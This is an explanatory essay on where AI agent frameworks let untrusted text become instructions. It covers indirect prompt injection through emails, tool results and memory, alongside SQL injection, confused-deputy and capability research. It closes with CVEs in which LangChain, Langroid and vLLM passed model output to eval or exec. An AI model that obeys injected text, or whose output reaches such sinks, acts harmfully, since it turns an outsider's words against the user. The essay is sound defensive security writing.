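# Where AI agent frameworks blur the boundary between data and instructions

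## How an agent framework turns text into actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email, booking travel or changing code. The model itself only takes in and produces text. An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or Dify, is a software library that connects the model to tools, memory and documents, and runs the loop between them. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term in the research literature and defined it as "reusable software infrastructure" for developing and running agents.

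Computer security depends on keeping data apart from instructions. Data is text that a program stores, displays or computes with, and instructions are text that a program carries out. An agent framework exists to turn data into instructions, so that a sentence in an email can become a calendar entry. Security flaws arise where a stranger's text becomes running code, or an order that the agent carries out, in a way that neither the user nor the developer intended. The places where data becomes instructions are hard to find by reading source code alone. Barke and Murali (2026) observe in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories and execution traces, and that the agent may rewrite some of these while it runs.

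### One request, from email to calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest email and add the meeting to the calendar if the email gives a time and a place. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this task in its experiments, and the task is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The framework starts by assembling a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about what the agent is for. The framework then adds descriptions of the available tools, here one that reads mail and one that creates calendar events. It also adds anything relevant from memory, perhaps a note that the user dislikes meetings before ten, and then the request itself. Some agents also search a collection of documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents,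 describes the usual design, in which a retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, finds stored passages whose numbers are close to the query's, and appends those passages to the prompt.

Frameworks do much of this by pasting text together. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* joins a sentence announcing the tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one text, in that order. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's models also receive their tool definitions inside the system message. A research system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) puts the agent's profile, its retrieved memories and the current task into a single user prompt, where only some dashes and the words "Past Experience" separate the memories from the rest.

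The model then returns text that may contain a tool call. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled values. In the first round, the call is for the latest email, which has not been fetched yet. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states that a language model "cannot act; it can only produce text". The surrounding system holds the functions, network addresses and credentials, so the framework extracts the call from the model's output, looks up the function with that name and runs it with the user's mail password or access key.

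The function returns the email. The framework appends it to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the calendar tool, with a title, time and place taken from the email. The framework runs that function too, appends the result and sends the conversation to the model a third time. The model then outputs a sentence for the user and no tool call, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same cycle as a loop that continues as long as the model's response contains a tool call. Frameworks commonly cap the loop at 5 to 20 tool calls per user query, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026).

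*AgentSys* (2026) gives the loop a formal statement. At each step the next action comes from the set

A = {stop} ∪ {call(t, x) : t ∈ T, x ∈ Xₜ}

where T is the set of tools and Xₜ is the set of inputs that tool t accepts. The model produces a probability for each action from the current context, which contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the trace of all earlier actions and their results. The email is one of those results. It therefore sits in the same context as the user's request, and the next action depends on both.

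*Isolated but Exposed* describes a further step for agents with long-term memory, in which the framework saves each input with the action that followed it, for retrieval in later rounds. A tool's response counts as an input, so the stranger's email is saved too, and its text can appear in a prompt weeks after the user has deleted the message.

### One sequence of tokens

Before this text reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are units such as a word or part of a word. A chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool, and writes them one after another with special marker tokens at the boundaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result "a single flat token sequence". It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The system prompt, the request and the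 email are all parts of this one sequence, with no separate channels.

With modern templates, only the template itself can insert a marker token. If the sender of an email types out the characters of a marker, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens, as Edelman and colleagues explain. The email's true boundaries are therefore always recoverable. A very small neural network could find them by looking back to the role name that follows the most recent marker.

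A large trained model does not have to use that method, however. Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on writing style, meaning and formatting that merely resembles a marker, and that they can treat text in a tool result as if the user had written it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by measuring models' internal activity, in which style often outweighed the role label.

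Models also learn through training what each role is supposed to mean. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source and puts tool messages and quoted text at the bottom, under "No Authority". A model should follow instructions found there only if someone with authority has delegated that authority to them. OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow the spec, according to the same document. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 Mini scored 0.83 on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, and a version with extra training scored 0.95. That is a real improvement, but an operating system's access check refuses every request that lacks permission unless it has a bug.

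Telling the model to disregard the email would not help, because the user wants the time and place of the meeting to come from it. Ye and colleagues write that content with a tool label "should be incorporated, but never obeyed". This rule is hard to follow because "please come to room 4 at three" is both information about a meeting and a request.

### What a tool schema checks

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. A calendar tool's schema might require a title (text), a start time (a date and time) and attendees (a list of addresses). In some settings the schema only guides the model, which follows it on what OpenAI calls a "best effort" basis, so the framework has to check the arguments itself. The blog post *Better Models* reports that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add made-up fields when they call the file-editing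 tool of an agent named Pi, although the edit is usually correct. Pi rejects these calls and asks the model to try again. Older Claude models did not have this problem.

Strict mode applies the check while the model is generating text. At each step, the software lets the model choose only among tokens that keep the output valid under the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says this guarantees that the model names a tool that exists and gives arguments of the right types. For example, a booking tool that expects a number of passengers will receive 2 rather than "two".

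This guarantee covers only the format of the output, so a valid calendar call can invite the wrong person. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that correctly formatted results "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may fill the fields with invented values when its input is unrelated to the schema.

The narrower a schema's fields are, the more protection it gives. If the calendar field permits only "work" or "home", no email can put a third value there. But a plain-text field accepts a meeting title, a file path or a fragment of program code, and the schema can't distinguish between them. Some tools have no structured fields at all. OpenAI's custom tools accept any string from the model unless the developer adds a grammar, and the company's first example is a tool that executes arbitrary Python code.

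### Four points where text changes status

The email enters the agent as data. Its text, or text the model derived from it, can become something else in four places.

An agent framework may pass a model's output to an interpreter, a program that executes code it receives as text. Suppose the user asks how many hours of meetings the week holds. The model writes a line of Python to add them up, and the framework passes that line to eval, a Python function that evaluates a string as an expression. Until then, the line is only text. If an email the model read influenced the line, the email's sender has influenced what the machine executes. This can allow remote code execution, in which an outsider causes a machine to run code of the outsider's choosing. It is usually among the worst results a software flaw can have. Command shells, template engines and databases are also interpreters, and the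 database version of this problem is called SQL injection. A common precaution is to run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it away from the machine's other files, its network and its credentials, although hostile code can still run inside it.

Text can also direct an action when it becomes an argument to a privileged function. The calendar function runs with the user's credentials, and the calendar service sends an invitation to every address in the attendee field. An address taken from the email, though it isn't code, therefore directs an act that the email's sender had no right to perform. File paths, web addresses and account numbers can do the same in other tools. Such functions often have wide access because, as *MalTool* (2026) points out, a tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, including the agent's memory and stored credentials.

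Developers check these arguments against a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist rejects listed bad forms and accepts everything else, so it misses any bad form its author didn't anticipate. An allowlist accepts only listed good forms, so its typical mistake is to reject something legitimate, which users tend to notice and report. Capabilities address the same problem by controlling what a call is authorized to use. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.

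Saved state is a third place where text can turn into actions. An agent may wait hours for a reply, so the framework saves its messages, settings and pending calls to a file or database and later rebuilds them as working objects in the program, a step called deserialization. Some storage formats hold only numbers, text and lists, but others, such as Python's pickle, can also specify which objects to construct and which functions to call during loading. Anyone who can alter data saved in such a format can influence which code runs when the agent resumes. The same danger exists if the framework can mistake ordinary message text for part of the saved structure.

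The last place is the prompt, where the email may contain a sentence asking the agent to forward the user's mail to somebody else. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. It is direct when the untrusted party types it into the conversation, as when a customer tries to override the instructions of a shop's chatbot. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page, a retrieved document or a saved memory. The user is then usually the victim and may never see the text.

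Ordinary program code determines what happens at the interpreter, at the privileged function and when saved state is rebuilt. A developer can find the line responsible for a flaw, and a correct fix holds for every input. No line of code determines how the model responds to text in the prompt. Whether the agent forwards the mail depends on the model's training and the email's exact wording, and a developer can only estimate the odds by trying many examples.

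Security engineers call the point where untrusted text enters a program a source, and the operation where it can do harm a sink. An email is a source, while eval, a calendar function and the loading of saved state are sinks. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a value from source to sink through the code. In an agent, the path often runs through the model, which may copy the text, rephrase it or act on it, and the code does not record which words in the prompt led to which words in the output. A successful injection can use this path to deliver text to a sink. Fixing the sink still works because the fix does not depend on how the model behaves.

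Public records of flaws mostly describe the sink. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in a public catalogue that gives one flaw a unique identifier and states which product and versions it affects. Many flaws also get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The score rates severity, not the likelihood of an attack, and reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much damage can follow. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) examined the advisories that GitHub publishes about open-source packages. These list a severity level, a CVE identifier where one exists and a category of programming weakness, such as code injection or deserialization of untrusted data, but they have no field for whether a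 language model was involved. An advisory can therefore correctly identify the faulty call to eval but omit the email that reached it.

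## What SQL injection and capability research established

Databases, web pages and operating systems had trouble with data that turns into instructions decades before language model agents existed. Research on SQL injection showed how to stop a value from changing the structure of a command. Research on capabilities dealt with cases where a value leaves that structure intact but names a resource its sender has no right to access.

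### One login query, written two ways

SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. Suppose a website checks a login by looking in a table of users for a row with the right name and password. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of the password, but that makes no difference here.) The developer can build the query by joining strings:

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
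```

If a visitor types maria and tulip, the database receives this text:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'maria' AND password = 'tulip'
```

Before running it, the database's parser turns the text into a parse tree, which records how the parts fit together. The condition after WHERE becomes:

```
AND
├── name = 'maria'
└── password = 'tulip'
```

The quotation marks show where each string begins and ends. They are ordinary characters, though, and visitors can type them too. If the password field contains a quotation mark, the string ends there and the parser reads whatever follows as SQL. A visitor can use this to add an OR and a condition that is always true, which produces a different tree:

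```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── name = 'maria'
│   └── password = ''
└── (a condition that is always true)
```

Because OR is the top-level operator, the condition holds for every row, and the site logs the visitor in without a password. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, Su and Wassermann (2006) trace the problem to the web application handling the query as a plain sequence of characters while the database interprets it as a structured command. They mention a major university whose application site had a very similar flaw. An attacker could have retrieved personal information about any of hundreds of thousands of applicants, and the university had to notify all of them.

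The developer can instead write the query with placeholders:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends this text to the database first, and the parser builds a tree with AND at the top and two leaves reserved for values. The program then sends the name and password separately, and the database puts them into those leaves without parsing them as SQL. Because the tree is already complete, no value can add a branch to it. If the visitor types a quotation mark and an OR, the database compares that string with the stored password and finds no match.

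In a parameterised query, the database parses a template, called a prepared statement, before it receives the values. The protection depends on the database keeping the template and the values separate. Some client libraries only imitate parameters by escaping special characters in the values and pasting them into the query text, so a mistake in the escaping can still allow injection.

### A definition of injection

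Su and Wassermann knew of no earlier formal definition of SQL injection, so people could judge a defense only by examples, test results and informal argument. Their own definition starts with a program that builds a query q by joining pieces:

q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₗ

Each piece is either a constant string that the developer wrote or a user's input, possibly after some filtering. The developer also chooses a set U of grammatical forms that an input may take, such as text strings and numbers. The query is an injection attack if both of these conditions hold:

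1. q has a valid parse tree.
2. At least one input in q is not a valid syntactic form. In other words, the tree has no node of a kind listed in U whose leaves are exactly that input.

The first condition excludes garbled queries, which the database would reject anyway. The second distinguishes the honest login from the altered one. In the honest login, one node covers "tulip" and nothing else. In the altered login, the visitor's text includes the end of a string, the word OR and a separate comparison. These belong to different branches, so any node that contains them all also contains text that the developer wrote.

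The definition applies to any language with a grammar because it doesn't refer to quotation marks or a list of suspicious words. Su and Wassermann extend it to shell commands and to cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser.

The definition also explains why filters fail. In one of their examples, a shop's page doubles every quotation mark in the visitor's input, which is the correct way to escape text in SQL. But the database stores one field, the card type, as a number. Numbers in SQL need no quotation marks, so a visitor can extend the query's condition without typing one. A stricter filter that bans quotation marks would have the same gap and would also reject names such as O'Brian.

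Su and Wassermann built SQLCHECK, a tool that applies the definition while a program runs. It puts markers around each user input and lets the program assemble its query as usual. It then parses the result with a modified grammar that permits markers only around the forms in U. If parsing succeeds, SQLCHECK removes the markers and sends the query on. Otherwise, it blocks the query. They proved that this procedure lets a query through exactly when it is valid SQL and not an attack under their definition.

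SQLCHECK was tested on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, using attack and legitimate inputs that another research group had compiled from security advisories and similar sources. Across the ten programs, it blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The perfect score already followed from the proof, so the tests mainly showed that the code matched the theory.

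The attacks came from a general collection and were not designed to defeat SQLCHECK. The paper describes one way to do so. The markers were random four-letter strings, so an attacker who tried enough combinations could find them and fake the end of an input. The paper proposes looking for markers in the input and escaping them. Parameterised queries avoid this problem because they never put the value in the same string as the command.

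### Stored data in a later query

A parameter protects only the query that uses it. Suppose a visitor registers with a username that contains a quotation mark and some SQL. The registration page uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the name as typed without running the SQL. A year later, another developer writes a report that reads usernames from the database and inserts them into the text of a new query, assuming that data from the company's own database is safe. The stored name then changes the structure of the report's query.

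Security researchers call this second-order injection. Screening names at registration would not reliably prevent it, because whether a string is dangerous depends on how later programs use it, which the registration page's developer can't foresee. The remedy is to use parameters in every query, including those that use only stored data. SQLCHECK follows the same principle by marking every input that will enter a query, whatever its source.

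Some applications store pieces of queries on purpose. Su and Wassermann give the example of Bugzilla, a bug tracker that saves users' search conditions. A condition that is always true does no harm there, since it only lists more bugs. But a malicious user of such an application could save a command that deletes a table, give it an innocent label and wait for a colleague to run it. Parameterizing the query doesn't help, because the saved text has to run as SQL. A grammar check can still help, because the developer can add search conditions to U, the set of syntactic forms allowed in input, and leave out everything else.

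### Two parsers for one input

The shop's filter failed because it treated the card type as quoted text while the database read it as a number. Language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed from about 2010, treats such mismatches as a general cause of security flaws. In this view, every input format is a language, and any code that accepts or rejects input is a parser, even if it is only a few string comparisons. If the checker and the interpreter parse the same input differently, the interpreter carries out something other than what the checker approved.

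Web certificates had a flaw of this type. A certificate authority issues a certificate only after checking that the applicant controls the website named in it. In 2009 researchers showed that some browsers stopped reading the name at a zero byte while the authorities read past it, so a browser could accept a certificate for a different website from the one the authority had checked. HTML filters have a similar problem. Browsers repair malformed pages according to complicated rules, and a filter has to reproduce all of them to predict what the browser will run.

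More testing can't rule out every disagreement between parsers, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars, the kind that describe most programming languages, accept the same inputs. The researchers therefore recommend formats simple enough to compare, and a single parser at the program's boundary that passes only the parsed structure to the rest of the program.

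SQLCHECK is a second parser, so its grammar has to match the SQL dialect of the database behind it. Su and Wassermann considered putting the check inside the database's own parser, which would have removed the duplication. They decided against it because developers often move applications from one database to another and could lose the protection without noticing. A parameterised query avoids the matching problem for its values because no parser reads them as SQL.

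### Types that make the safe method compulsory

A large program may build queries in hundreds of places, and one forgotten parameter is enough for an attack. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, recommends that manufacturers use libraries that make the safe method the default and run automatic checks on every proposed code change, so that they don't depend on each developer's care.

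Google's database libraries use types to prevent SQL injection. A type is the category that a programming language assigns to a value, such as number or string, and a compiler can reject a program that passes the wrong type to a function. The libraries accept query text only as a special type, which a developer can create only from text in the program's own source code or by joining pieces that already have this type. A visitor's password is an ordinary string, so a program that joins it into a query does not compile. A username read from the database is also an ordinary string, so the same rule prevents second-order injection.

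Google's type for safe HTML works much the same way. Converting ordinary text to it escapes any characters that could start a script. A few functions skip the escaping for unusual cases, and security reviewers can concentrate on the places that call them.

Trusted Types brings this idea into the browser, and Chrome has included it since 2020. JavaScript has no compiler that could reject a program in advance, so the browser checks while the page is running. Once a site turns the feature on, the browser functions that could turn text into a script reject plain strings. They accept only special objects produced by the site's own conversion rules, called policies. Policies still need careful review, because one that returns its input unchanged would pass the browser's check and give no protection.

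Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, reported in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014) that script-injection bugs fell considerably in Google projects that adopted the HTML types. This is a company's account of its own products, not a controlled comparison. Still, one would expect a large effect when the compiler checks every call.

### Names that a placeholder cannot hold

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, column name or sort direction, because the database needs those to interpret the query before any values arrive. A shop that lets visitors sort products by price or date therefore can't pass the column name as a parameter. The usual solution is an allowlist of column names that the developer writes into the program. The visitor's choice selects one of them, so the visitor's own text never enters the query.

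Checking the grammar would not be enough here. A table name is a single leaf of the parse tree, and the policy in Su and Wassermann's tests permitted names as well as literals and arithmetic expressions. A visitor who could supply a table name could replace "products" with "salaries" without changing the query's structure, and this would not count as an injection attack under that policy. The database would still return the salaries if the website's account had permission to read them, even though the visitor did not.

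### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same problem in an operating system. He calls the account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. The events took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a right called "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

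The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

In this incident, the customer supplied a file name where a file name belonged, and the compiler wrote debugging output to the named file, as its developers intended. No text became code. The customer had no permission to change the billing records, but the compiler did. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone leads into using its authority for a person who lacks it.

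Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and rejects them:

- The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send their output there.
- It could refuse names in SYSX. However, that directory did not exist under that name when the developers wrote the code, and some users had a legitimate right to write there.
- It could refuse the name of the billing file. SYSX held other sensitive files, though, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

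According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its developers finished it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new right, though nobody had changed it. To discover the danger, someone would have had to reexamine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own rights and those of the person running it. The compiler could now open the debugging file with the customer's rights, and a request for the billing file would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file were already growing more complicated, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they formed a logical condition with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

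### Passing a file in place of its name

Hardy prefers to give the compiler capabilities, so that each reference to a file carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file from the start, and each customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them and so couldn't pass one to the compiler. The compiler would no longer have to handle file names or check permissions.

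Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" before Hardy's story, in a 1966 paper on computers that run several programs at once. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program, and the program refers to them by their position in the list. A program can supply any number, but the number can only select a right that the program already has.

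*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, it gives the file's name but presents no credential, and the operating system decides whether to allow it by checking who is running the program. The paper compares this to a building without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone it recognizes. A program that relies on ambient authority can't restrict a request to the rights of the customer it is serving.

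They also explain why access control lists, the usual method, lead to this problem. The list is attached to a file and records who may use it, but programs refer to the file separately, usually by name. Anyone can write down a name, even without access to the file, so the name may come from one person and the permission from another, as happened at Tymshare. A capability combines the reference with the permission, so a program always receives both from the same source.

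Ordinary Unix systems already have something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, use descriptors to fix the problem in Hardy's example. A launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which writes to it without needing the file's name. If the launcher has no more access than the customer, an attempt to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. Their main reservation is that ordinary access lists control the channels through which programs exchange descriptors.

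Miller and colleagues use a design that David Redell described in 1974 to show that capabilities can be revoked. Critics have long argued that they cannot be, and also that they spread without control. In the design, Alice gives Bob temporary access to a file through a capability for a forwarder, which passes his requests on to the file. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob's capability stops working, as does any copy he gave to others.

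The objection about uncontrolled spread goes back to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. In his example, one program writes a capability into shared memory, and another reads it and gains a right that the system's rules should have denied. Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits that programs can copy like any other data. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data and use different operations to read and write each, so permission to read someone's data doesn't let a program receive that person's capabilities. This applies type separation to authority. A program can store and copy any text, but the text can't become a right, much as a value in a parameterised query can't become SQL.

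Capabilities don't make confusion impossible. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can hold clearly separate capabilities and still try each one until one works, which brings back the compiler's problem. Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), also distinguishes the permissions a program holds from its authority, which includes whatever it can bring about by asking other programs. A customer without a capability for the billing file can still damage the records if some other program will edit them on request, so that program's developer has to decide which requests to honor.

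### Labels that follow the data

Parameterised queries and capabilities control what can happen at a sink, while information-flow control tracks data on its way there. Dorothy Denning gave information-flow control a mathematical basis in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

In Denning's model every piece of information belongs to a security class. The expression A → B means that information in class A may flow to class B. For any two classes, A ⊕ B is the lowest class that may receive information from both. The classes and these two relations form a lattice, a structure in which every pair of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. When a program computes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the flow is permissible only if

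class(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(xₙ) → class(y)

Information can also flow without being copied. If a program sets y to 1 when a secret value x is positive, and to 0 otherwise, anyone who sees y learns whether x is positive. Denning's model includes such implicit flows, so the security class of a condition counts toward the class of everything the program sets under that condition.

Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, but the same mathematics works for integrity, which means keeping unreliable data away from important decisions. A simple case needs only two classes, trusted and untrusted. Trusted information may flow anywhere, untrusted information may flow only to untrusted places, and a mixture of the two is untrusted.

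In the login example, the database should accept only trusted text as a command. The first version of the program joins the developer's trusted text with the visitor's untrusted password, which makes the whole string untrusted, so the rule blocks it. In the version with placeholders, the command contains only the developer's text and the password goes to a leaf that may hold untrusted data, so the rule allows both flows.

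Hardy's compiler also breaks the rule, because the customer chose the file and the compiler used its own special right to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formalized this connection in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They gave the first mathematical definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, for programs in a simplified language, and worked out how it relates to information-flow integrity. They also proved that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, which supports Miller and colleagues' argument against the common belief that the two are equivalent.

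The strict rule would forbid many harmless programs. When a visitor picks a sort order from an allowlist, the choice influences the query, so by Denning's logic the query is untrusted, even though the developer wrote every word of it. Practical systems therefore let developers declare a value trusted after a particular check, which is called endorsement. Developers have to get each of these exceptions right, and a system with too many of them offers little protection.

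### How far practice followed

The first public description of SQL injection appeared on Christmas Day 1998 in Phrack, an online magazine for hackers. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies its author as Jeff Forristal, who wrote as rain.forest.puppy. The article, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), reports that a colleague had told Microsoft about the flaw and that the company did not regard it as a problem. It recommends escaping quotation marks and checking that numbers contain only digits. It then gives a better solution, keeping the query in a procedure stored in the database and passing the visitor's input to it as parameters.

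The right remedy was therefore public from the start, but the tools came later. CISA and the FBI note that MySQL, a widely used free database, introduced prepared statements only in June 2004. Attackers were slow too. Tom Cross of IBM's security research group said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) that criminals had learned to exploit the flaw widely only in the previous year and a half.

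In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C places the peak of SQL injection attacks around 2010, some twelve years after the article that explained how to prevent them. He considers SQL injection largely solved for websites, where it is "now rarely seen", and attributes the improvement to better defaults and methods that followed a decade of breaches and leaks. He argues that prompt injection has no comparable cure.

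The vulnerability statistics seem to contradict him. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the standard list of programming weaknesses, ranks the most dangerous ones each year. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* puts cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Operating-system command injection is ninth, code injection tenth and deserialization of untrusted data fifteenth.

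The two sources measure different things. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), and each record counts once, however many websites run the affected product. Modern web frameworks use parameterised queries by default, so most large sites could be free of the flaw while small plug-ins and older business software keep producing new records. SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in the 2025 data, but the total number of CVE records also increased, and MITRE had changed how it assigns them to categories. The move from third to second place is therefore weak evidence that the problem is getting worse. David C gives no figures for websites.

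The ranking also lists how many of the flaws appear in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited: 4 for SQL injection and 20 for operating-system command injection. A single flaw can still do great damage. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers used SQL injection in one file-transfer product to affect thousands of organizations. In the alert, the agencies also criticize cleaning up input instead of using parameters, calling this approach brittle and hard to enforce across a large codebase.

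A later CISA review, published in August 2026, found that 41.5% of all entries in the catalog belong to "stubborn" weaknesses, types that have been in the Top 25 almost every year since 2019 (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). Three of the ten most common weaknesses today would already have met MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", which covers well-documented mistakes that are trivial to exploit. CISA blames the way software companies are run, since the technical solutions have existed for years.

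Capabilities are less widely used than parameterised queries. Miller and colleagues found that the standard file permissions of Unix and Windows NT lacked all the properties that distinguish capability systems. Desktop programs still mostly open files by name, with all the rights of the person running them. Phones and sandboxed desktop applications come closer to Hardy's solution. When a user picks a photo in the system's file chooser, the application can receive access to that photo alone and needs no permission to search the rest of the disk.

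## Reported flaws: frameworks that run model output or saved data as code

Early agent frameworks built commands much as the vulnerable login page did, but in Python instead of SQL, and the visitor's input passed through a language model before reaching the interpreter. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) treat flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model as a separate class. Their examples include LangChain's calculator, Langroid's table calculations and vLLM's tool-call parser.

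### LangChain's calculator

Models from early 2023 often got long multiplications wrong but could write a correct line of Python to calculate them. LangChain's LLMMathChain therefore put the user's question into a prompt that asked for Python code, ran the model's answer with Python's exec function, and returned the result. The task needed only numbers and arithmetic signs, but exec runs any Python code, including commands that read files or start other programs. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the code-hosting company's vulnerability database, prompt injection could run arbitrary code this way in every version up to 0.0.131. The severity score is 9.8, partly because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by another user.

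LangChain later replaced exec with numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. Numexpr was a much narrower interpreter, but at the time it passed the text to Python's eval. Another vulnerability record, CVE-2023-39631, followed later that year.

A second LangChain component, PALChain, handled word problems. The model wrote a short Python program to compute the answer, and LangChain ran it. These programs needed variables and several steps, so a calculator could not replace the interpreter. After CVE-2023-36258 recorded that PALChain would also run harmful programs, the developers tried to keep Python while rejecting dangerous code. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reports that this fix failed because it did not prohibit imports, so a program could load other modules, including ones that control the operating system. LangChain 0.0.306 fixed the flaw.

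GitLab still wrongly states in the "solution" field that no solution is available, although its own description of the flaw names 0.0.306 as the first safe version.

### Langroid's table calculations

Langroid, another Python framework, has an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. The model fills in a structured query plan, in which one field holds a calculation to perform on the retrieved records, such as an average. Langroid passed that field to the eval function of pandas, a library for working with tables. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an attacker could use the field to make the agent run malicious commands on the host system.

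A schema check could not have caught this, because the calculation was a plain-text field.

Langroid 0.53.15 cleaned the input to block what Debian's *CVE-2025-46725* calls "the most common attack vectors", and its developers added warnings to the documentation. The same code change addressed a similar flaw in Langroid's agent for tables, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). That agent's filter failed about nine months later. *CVE-2026-25481 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives two causes. A helper function returned "false" for invalid input instead of raising an error, and the filter did not restrict access to some of Python's internal attributes. Langroid 0.59.32 fixed both.

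This filter did contain an allowlist of the table methods that an expression could call, but the allowlist did not restrict access to those attributes.

### A parser that evaluated its input

In the LangChain and Langroid cases, the developers wanted the model to write something that would run, whereas vLLM's developers only wanted to read a tool call. vLLM runs language models on a server and lets applications send them requests. Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder writes its tool calls as tagged text, so vLLM needs a parser to turn the text "2" into the number 2 where a tool expects a number.

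The parser looked up each argument's type in the tool's schema. If the type was missing or unrecognized, it passed the argument to eval. This turns "2" into a number and a bracketed list into a list, but eval also runs function calls. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), from a database of open-source flaws, lists three conditions for reaching the eval call: the server's operator had enabled tool calling, the operator had selected this parser, and the parser received a call with an argument of unknown type. A logged-in user who could get the model to output suitable text could then run code on the server. This code ran during parsing, before the application could decide whether to allow the tool call.

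The developer ranpox (2025) submitted the parser on July 22, 2025. An automated reviewer, Google's Gemini Code Assist, labeled the eval call a critical vulnerability. It noted that the developers could delete the call because the existing code would return the argument as a plain string if other conversions failed. A vLLM maintainer merged the parser the same day "to unblock model usage". The developers disclosed the flaw on August 20 and released a version without the eval call that day, according to *CVE-2025-9141*, a page from the cloud security company Wiz.

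The software company Red Hat rated the flaw important rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials (Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141*). That rating is reasonable if the attacker logs in directly. But the credentials may belong to an application that forwards text from customers or web pages, and the people who wrote that text don't need a login.

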